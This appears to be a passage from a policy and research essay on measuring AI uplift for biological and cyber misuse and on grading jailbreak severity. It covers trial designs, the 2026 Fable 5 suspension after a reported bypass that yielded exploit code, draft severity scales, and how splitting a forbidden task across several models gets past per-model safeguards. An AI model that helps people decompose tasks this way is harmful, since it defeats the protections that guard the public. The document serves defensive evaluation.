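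Even if the 89.6% figure were reliable, it would be hard to interpret, because the safeguards may not have reacted to most of the questions, just as two Claude models almost never refused those in WMDP. On the long virology task, however, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested without a human user refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who got such a refusal could have switched to another model. The platform logged messages to the models, so analyzing what people did after each refusal would give much better evidence than their notes.

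The results show that safeguards left a large uplift on these questions, but not how much larger it would have been without safeguards or how much came from having several models. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that misleading answers may deter people better than refusals, since a refusal prompts them to look elsewhere. They didn't assign anyone to receive one or the other, and a model that misled suspected attackers would sometimes mislead honest users too.

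### Why the two studies disagree

If the success rate without AI is 5%, the odds ratio from the computer-based study implies that AI multiplies it by about 2.4 to 5.3. The laboratory study's estimate for a typical task is 0.74 to 2.62. These intervals barely overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the uplift was larger in the study that left them on.

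One difference is that participants at a computer only had to answer questions correctly, and many of the questions listed the possible answers. Participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, act on the reply and do everything else correctly. A benchmark question also includes the details that an expert considered relevant, which a novice looking at a failed experiment may not know to mention.

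Novices are also poor at recognizing bad advice. In the computer-based study, people with AI who said they were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy. A confident mistake there meant one wrong answer, whereas in a laboratory it can waste days. Joe Torres, a senior author of the laboratory trial, gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

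Some of the difficulty may lie in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by doing or watching. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But SecureBio and the research organization RAND analyzed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who present this analysis in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, conclude that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier and report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

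If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat with current models could produce a larger uplift, and the 2025 result shouldn't reassure anyone about them. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since over half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But very few people in either group completed the full core sequence.

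The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. On most of the computer-based tasks with data for both, a model working alone scored higher than novices using models. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so extra use alone may not have helped.

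Benchmarks and laboratory trials cannot replace each other. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, notes that before the laboratory trial began, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do the work. Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia have a $3.4 million grant to study how well benchmark scores track laboratory ability (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

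### Developers' own trials

Developers run uplift trials mainly to decide how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes a test of one suspected bottleneck, such as laboratory skill, from a simulation of a large part of an attack that people attempt with and without the model. It adds that a simulation can also show whether proposed safeguards are adequate. (The Forum helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.)

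Zhang and colleagues summarize the trials that Anthropic reported in its 2025 system cards for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Novices worked over an extended period on acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The trials measured what one model adds, so they don't show what someone could do by combining it with others.

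Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies were also very small, often with eight to ten participants. Suppose five people work with the model and five without, and four of the first group succeed but only one of the second. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 10% of the time. Grading work on a scale gives more information than a pass or fail, but a few unusually able people can still decide the result.

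*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. The study was too small for a statistically significant result, but watching the participants work helped the researchers identify several points where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate users.

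### A trial with four arms

To test safeguards against people who can split the work, researchers would need to assign participants to four groups, or arms. All participants would have internet access, the same training and the same number of hours.

- The **internet arm** has no AI.
- The **single-model arm** has the target model with all its safeguards on.
- The **pool arm** has the same safeguarded target, several other safeguarded models and open-weight helpers that don't refuse.
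- The **unguarded arm** has only the target, with its safeguards off.

Suppose 7% of people in the internet arm finish the task, 9% in the single-model arm, 17% in the pool arm and 20% in the unguarded arm.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model minus internet | Uplift from the safeguarded target alone | 2 points |
| Unguarded minus internet | Uplift from the target without safeguards | 13 points |
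| Unguarded minus single-model | What the safeguards prevent if people have no other model | 11 points |
| Pool minus internet | Uplift from all the models together | 10 points |
| Pool minus single-model | What a trial with one model would miss | 8 points |
| Unguarded minus pool | How far people with the pool fall short of those with the unguarded target | 3 points |

Uplift is 8 points higher in the pool arm than in the single-model arm. A developer that ran only the single-model and unguarded arms would miss this and report that its safeguards removed 11 of the 13 points of uplift.

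Splitting may not account for all of the 8-point difference between the pool and single-model arms. Some people might finish with the helpers alone, and others might catch a mistake by comparing two models' answers. Logs would show who sent which parts to which model, but the people who split their tasks might also be the most capable. A fifth arm with the pool but without the target would show how much the target contributed, like the third run in the clock contest.

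The comparison between the unguarded and pool arms is also imperfect, because the pool contains models with different strengths and could do better than the unguarded target. To isolate the effect of the target's safeguards on someone who has other models, the researchers would have to add an arm that uses the whole pool with only the target's safeguards switched off.

Neither of the two large studies has this structure. Hong and colleagues compared the internet with several models without classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with several safeguarded models. The participants, tasks and models all differed between the studies, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't give the effect of safeguards.

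The analysis should count each person in the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used everything in it. It would then measure the effect of access, which is what a developer or regulator can change. If few novices in the pool arm think of splitting the task, the trial may suggest much less risk than automated cross-model tests, in which a program always splits it. That result would be accurate for novices working without help, but it would be out of date as soon as someone published an easy tool for splitting tasks. The researchers could give half of the pool arm such a tool to measure its effect.

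### How many people the trial needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates in two arms and *p̄* their average. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each arm needs about

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. If AI doubled the laboratory trial's internet-only rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, then *p̄* is 0.099, the top of the fraction is about 1.395 and the bottom is 0.066², or 0.00436. That gives about 320 people per arm, or 1,280 for four arms, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

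| Success rates to tell apart | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 6.6% and 33% | 35 |
| 25% and 50% | 58 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 320 |
| 17% and 20% | 2,600 |

The first row shows that the existing trial, with 76 people in the smaller group, would very probably have detected a fivefold increase. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Smaller effects could still matter, but it makes sense to establish how large an effect would change a decision before paying for enough people to detect it.

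As the last row shows, the four-arm trial would need about 2,600 people in each arm to distinguish the invented pool arm, where 17% finish, from the unguarded arm, where 20% do. A trial with 320 per arm might find no significant difference between them, but that would not show that the pool had fully defeated the safeguards. The researchers should publish the confidence interval for the difference along with the test result.

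Four arms also allow six comparisons, and with that many, one may look significant by chance. If the researchers chose three in advance and corrected for testing all three, each arm would need about 430 people instead of 320. A one-sided test, like the one in the laboratory trial, would reduce the 320 to about 250. But it assumes only an increase matters, and bad advice from a model could plausibly make novices do worse.

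If all 1,280 people attended 39 four-hour sessions, the trial would take nearly 200,000 participant hours. At $28 an hour, the rate Zhang and colleagues paid participants who didn't program, pay alone would be about $5.6 million. Yet GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the laboratory trial, identifies talent, particularly for running operations, as a bigger obstacle than cost. It recommends repeating such trials every six months, which would be difficult at this size.

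A cheaper plan would first test all four arms on computer-based tasks, then repeat only the most important comparison in the laboratory. For short questions, the same person can work under several conditions, as Zhang and colleagues' non-science group did, so differences in ability between people matter less. Reusing participants works poorly for a laboratory project lasting weeks, because someone who has learned a technique in one condition still knows it in the next.

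### Counting partial progress

Researchers can also learn more from each participant by recording how far they got. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into a total of 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Their statistical model estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The 21 out of 22 result is less conclusive than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has normally passed the four before it, so one early advantage can show up at every later step. Some steps, such as reporting that one has started, also measure very little. And the extra progress didn't lead to more people finishing the core sequence, possibly because they met the same obstacle a little later.

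Progress scores are still useful because a trial with about 175 people per arm could detect an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in the average score from AI access. The researchers should choose the steps and their weights before seeing any results, and give little weight to steps that most of the internet arm passes anyway. To test safeguards, they should also record where each person stopped and whether a refusal, a wrong answer or a failed experiment came just before. If people in the single-model arm mostly stop at a refusal and people in the pool arm get past that point, the extra models are probably helping them get around the safeguard.

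### Harmless tasks and ethics

No trial should have novices make a dangerous pathogen, so the tasks have to be harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues used materials that don't cause disease in people and kept the tasks separate, so participants never combined them into one working process. This protects everyone involved but leaves out the planning and integration that a real project needs. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

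If a trial uses a harmless task that the model has no reason to refuse, the single-model and unguarded arms will do equally well, and the safeguards will appear useless. The developer would have to train a test version of the model to treat the harmless task as forbidden, as with clock repair in the proposed contest. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check that this version blocks direct requests for the task about as often as the real model blocks dangerous requests. They should also check that the parts of the harmless task resemble ordinary work as closely as the parts of a dangerous task do. Otherwise, splitting will be easier or harder in the trial than it would be for an attacker.

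Participants need to know that they may receive an unguarded model and practise getting around safeguards. The researchers can restrict that model to supervised computers, log every conversation and keep participants from taking transcripts home. Since the pool includes several companies' products, each company would have to agree to the tests. Otherwise, a participant could lose an account for following instructions.

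An ethics board approved the laboratory trial, and an advisory group of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists assessed the risks of publishing it. A trial of split tasks would need the publication review even more, because a successful participant's transcript would show readers how to divide a forbidden task. The researchers could publish the success rates, uncertainty intervals and broad reasons for failure without releasing the transcripts.

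## Grading what a successful attack adds

When someone reports a working bypass, the developer has days to decide how serious it is, far less time than an uplift trial takes. As in a trial, the developer compares what attackers can do with the bypass against what they could do without it. In June 2026, a dispute over one such comparison took Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

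On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

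The government had reason to take the report seriously. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so the public's access to them depends on its safeguards. Within three days of release, officials received the report that someone had got past those safeguards, and they could not yet know how much further the technique went. This account of their concern is a reconstruction because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details and officials described their evidence to the company only verbally.

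Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

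Anthropic later tested more models and found that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All the models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results hold, an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could have got the same results from another model. But Anthropic doesn't report how many tries the other models had or whether its testers pointed them to the right code, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know roughly where it is. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report. To show directly that the technique could not reach the model's rarer abilities, Anthropic would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

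Anthropic called the reported behaviour routine defensive work, but its July list of restricted uses puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse. The two statements are compatible because defenders write short demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. Still, the exploit code was closer to the prohibited activities than "routine" suggests.

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgment covers the safeguards as a whole, and Anthropic doesn't claim that CAISI confirmed its comparison with weaker models. The government lifted the controls only after the fix, so its decision doesn't show whether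 it had come to agree with Anthropic about the original bypass.

Outside specialists gave some support to each side. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the Fable 5 bypass "alleged" and narrow, but argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 11 of them worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. It credited Anthropic with the improvement but expected the count of 11 to rise, because the suspension had cut its testing short. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, separately claimed to have obtained useful answers on cybersecurity and chemistry from Fable 5 by using several agents.

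Counting working jailbreaks can't settle such a dispute, because eleven trivial bypasses would matter less than one that gave a criminal the abilities of Mythos 5. In June, the industry had no agreed way to express that difference in severity.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (none) to 4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A grader scores a jailbreak on four factors and adds the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

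Scoring starts with capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets a 0 overall, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that many programs use. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it scores zero, even though the model's output is the same.

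The draft also lowers the gain for a technique that produces many wrong results along with the right ones, because the attacker then needs an expert to sort them. A grader should apply the same reduction to the alternatives. A weaker model that lists the right flaw among fifty false alarms is less useful to an attacker than a jailbroken model that names it directly, even though both "can identify" it.

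The sum sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. One reason the draft gives for raising it is that a jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk. The draft doesn't make clear whether graders can raise the level for this reason when a finding's scoring stopped at zero.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. The framework is very similar to the proposal from Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that one grew out of the other.

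| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 4 for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts | 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 3 for about what a model without safeguards can do |
| Breadth, or scope | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 if it works unchanged in two unrelated kinds of attack |
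| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI | 0 if experts must steer it, 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| Discoverability, or discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special equipment, 3 if anyone can look it up |

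The Forum groups the scores into severity, meaning how bad the consequences could be, and likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find and use the technique. Capability gain still has the most influence on the final rating. But the Forum interprets a zero differently. It says such a jailbreak may still be harmful and companies should handle it under their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

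The top score for gain is harder to interpret. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, while a 0 means that it offers nothing beyond other available tools. If the 3 refers to the same model without its safeguards, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a model no better than those tools would fit both descriptions. Presumably the 0 takes priority, but the Forum should say so before anyone uses the ratings.

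The ambiguity matters less for a leading model, because a good jailbreak takes away little of its ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. A grader therefore shouldn't assume that a model's help will be poor because the jailbreak looks clumsy.

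### Which alternatives belong in the baseline

Both frameworks are right to score a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's existing options. If a criminal can already buy an attack that floods a website with traffic, a model that helps arrange the same attack adds no risk, and working on that jailbreak leaves the developer less time for a worse one. Tom's Hardware gives this example and notes that the score would rise if the model's version were better than anything for sale.

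Deciding what counts as already available is difficult. Suppose one technique jailbreaks five companies' models, all equally capable. Each company compares its jailbroken model with the other four jailbroken models, finds that they can do the same, and records a gain of zero. All five companies then rate the technique as harmless, although nobody could get the forbidden help without it.

A score from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* goes to the opposite extreme. It rises with the number of companies affected:

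score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*T* + 0.30*F*),

where *V* is the share of vendors on which the technique works, *M* the share of models, *T* the share of subjects and *F* the fidelity of the output. A technique that works on all of five vendors gets 2 points more from the first term than one that works on a single vendor. This suits the case of the five companies, but the formula has no term for what attackers could do otherwise. A technique that persuades every model in the world to repeat an encyclopedia article would score well.

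A grader can avoid both errors by treating the technique as one finding and asking what attackers would lose if every company blocked it. The baseline then contains the other models with working safeguards and open-weight models that have none. Anthropic's June statement meets this standard, at least in outline, because Anthropic said the other models needed no bypass.

A second baseline, using rival models jailbroken by any known cheap method, would also be informative. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $58, so attackers can in practice use Grok without its safeguards for many tasks. But if this were the only baseline, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest, since each could excuse a bypass by pointing to Grok. A large difference between the two baselines would show regulators that another company has the weakest safeguards.

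### When a small gain completes a task

A bypassed model is useful to an attacker who splits a task if it can do the part that the alternatives can't, even if it is no better than them overall.

Anthropic's definition of capability gain could cover this. It measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, which include every helper model they could combine with the target. In practice, though, Anthropic describes the test as whether existing tools can reach the same capability as the jailbroken model, and in June it checked the other models one at a time. The breadth score can also underrate attacks that combine models, because narrow techniques score low and an attacker who has a helper for the other steps may need only a narrow technique. The draft's rationale, that a broad technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack, holds for an attacker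 who uses only the target.

The rule on combined findings closes part of this gap, because two open jailbreaks that are dangerous together could get a higher grade than either alone. But an open-weight helper model with no safeguards isn't an open finding, and neither is a rival model that properly answers a harmless question, so the rule doesn't count them. Press accounts of the Forum's framework don't mention any rule for combinations.

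Suppose researchers find a bypass that gets the target model to do one of the three parts of a break-in. They test it on 200 tasks in a simulated company, each of which requires all three parts. The attacker also has an open-weight helper model that doesn't refuse requests and a rival commercial model with its safeguards on. Every setup gets the same number of model calls.

| Models used | Tasks completed out of 200 | Share |
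|---|---|---|
| Target with the bypass | 14 | 7% |
| Helper | 16 | 8% |
| Rival | 2 | 1% |
| Helper and rival | 22 | 11% |
| Helper, rival and target, no bypass | 24 | 12% |
| Helper, rival and target with the bypass | 78 | 39% |

When a grader compares the bypassed target with the best single alternative, the target scores 7% and the alternative scores 8%. The capability gain is therefore zero, and under Anthropic's draft the scoring stops there.

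A grader who looks at the whole pool asks how far the bypass raises its success rate. If *R*₀ is the rate with the target's safeguards working and *R*₁ the rate with the bypass, the bypass contributes

*R*₁ − *R*₀ = 39% − 12% = 27 percentage points.

With 200 tasks, the margin of error is eight points at most, so this isn't chance. The target mostly fails alone because it still refuses the last part of the task, which the helper does readily. The helper fails because it usually gets the middle part wrong, and the bypass unlocks exactly that. (The cross-model gain is 31 points here, because its baseline is the helper alone.)

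In the table, the pool completes 22 tasks without the target and 24 with the protected target, so a perfect patch would remove 27 of the 28 points that the target adds. The remaining point comes from answers that the target is supposed to give.

In this example, a grader who compared the models only on the middle part would have noticed the difference. But small differences on each part can compound into a large one over a whole task. If the best alternative gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time and the bypassed model 95%, the alternative completes about 35% of the tasks and the bypassed model about 60%.

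Using a pool of models as the baseline can also lower a grade. Suppose a bypassed model finds 40 of 50 hidden flaws and the best alternative finds 25. If three alternatives together find 38, and adding the bypassed model raises the total to 41, the bypass adds 15 flaws compared with the best alternative but only three compared with the pool. The objection from decomposition therefore doesn't justify treating every narrow bypass as serious. It also does little to support the government's case in June, because a pool whose models can already find Amazon's vulnerabilities gains nothing from another model that finds the same ones. The objection would help that case if the models in the pool found those vulnerabilities only rarely, or if the technique also worked on harder code.

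As other models improve, the bypassed model's lead over the best of them can only shrink, as with Log4Shell, but its contribution to a pool can grow. In the example, the bypassed target completes just 7% of the tasks alone, so the bypass would probably add only a few points if no available helper could do the last part of the break-in. If a new open-weight model could do that part, the same bypass would add 27 points. A company that closes a finding because it adds zero points should therefore keep it on file and grade it again when the pool changes.

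A pool test takes longer than asking three other models to repeat a result. A company could publish a provisional grade based on the three-model comparison, then run the pool test before treating a grade of zero as final.

### What the grade should trigger

Companies have separate tools for judging the severity of software flaws and deciding what to do about them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from three of these tools. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC helps companies decide how soon to act. The jailbreak frameworks combine severity and likelihood, and leave most decisions about how soon to act to each company.

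Patching is the obvious response when a filter can recognize the technique, but it can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier blocked more ordinary coding requests, so patching every finding with zero gain would make the product steadily worse. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for reporting them. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A company should start work before that point, and a large measured contribution to a realistic pool should be enough reason to do so.

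If a patch will take weeks, the company can restrict access to the function that the bypass unlocks. In the invented example, it could limit the middle part of the task to verified security staff and leave everything else running. That would have far fewer side effects than the June suspension, which cut off every customer as well as outside testers like 0DIN. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so honest users still get some help. Attackers get that help too, so Opus 4.8's answers belong in *R*₀.

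After the patch, testers should run the whole pool again. The 99% that Anthropic reports for its new classifier applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who rewords the request may still get the missing part. In the example, the fix has worked if the pool's success rate falls back to about 12% when testers know about the patch and try to get around it.

A jailbreak scale has nothing to grade when the target model broke no rule. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, for example, needed no jailbreak to have Claude write an ordinary program for Llama to alter. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident more by its consequences than by the technique, which would at least cover such cases. The remedy for them would have to be account monitoring or access limits, and it should apply to whichever part of the task the fewest honest users need, even if another company's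 model supplies that part.

### Who should learn of a weakness that spans companies

Researchers can report bypasses in Fable 5 through the program that Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a platform for security reports. There is no obvious place to report that Fable 5, a rival model and an open-weight helper can together do what none of them can do alone. Each company could truthfully answer that its own model did nothing seriously wrong. AI Frontiers calls effective reporting channels for outside researchers a matter of public safety, even for jailbreaks of a single model.

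The companies have a private channel for sharing information. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement covering threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw in a model, which fits a split task poorly, but its definition of threats includes methods of attack, so members could share a split-task attack as a threat.

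The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which companies inform an authority within a set time after an incident, and from incident response, in which they work with those affected to contain the damage. Handling a weakness that spans companies requires elements of all three before anyone has exploited it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently, but this promise doesn't bind other companies whose models supplied the remaining parts of an attack.

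One sensible arrangement would give the full method to a single coordinator able to test several companies' models, such as AISI or CAISI. The coordinator would reproduce the attack and measure how much less often it succeeds when each model is removed from the pool. It would also remove models in pairs, because if two models can supply the same part, removing only one may have no effect. Each company whose model contributes would then learn which of its answers the attack uses, what they combine into and how much they contribute. It wouldn't need the prompts that work on its competitors' models. If a company couldn't or wouldn't act within an agreed time, the coordinator would tell the others, since they might be able to block a different part.

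The public should get the grade, the pool it is based on and the date, but not the method. Customers and regulators could then see that a problem exists and whether it still appears in later tests.

Open-weight developers also need to know, so that they can change their next release, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If the helper in the example is one of those copies, the coordinator has to treat its contribution as permanent and look for a fix in the other two models.
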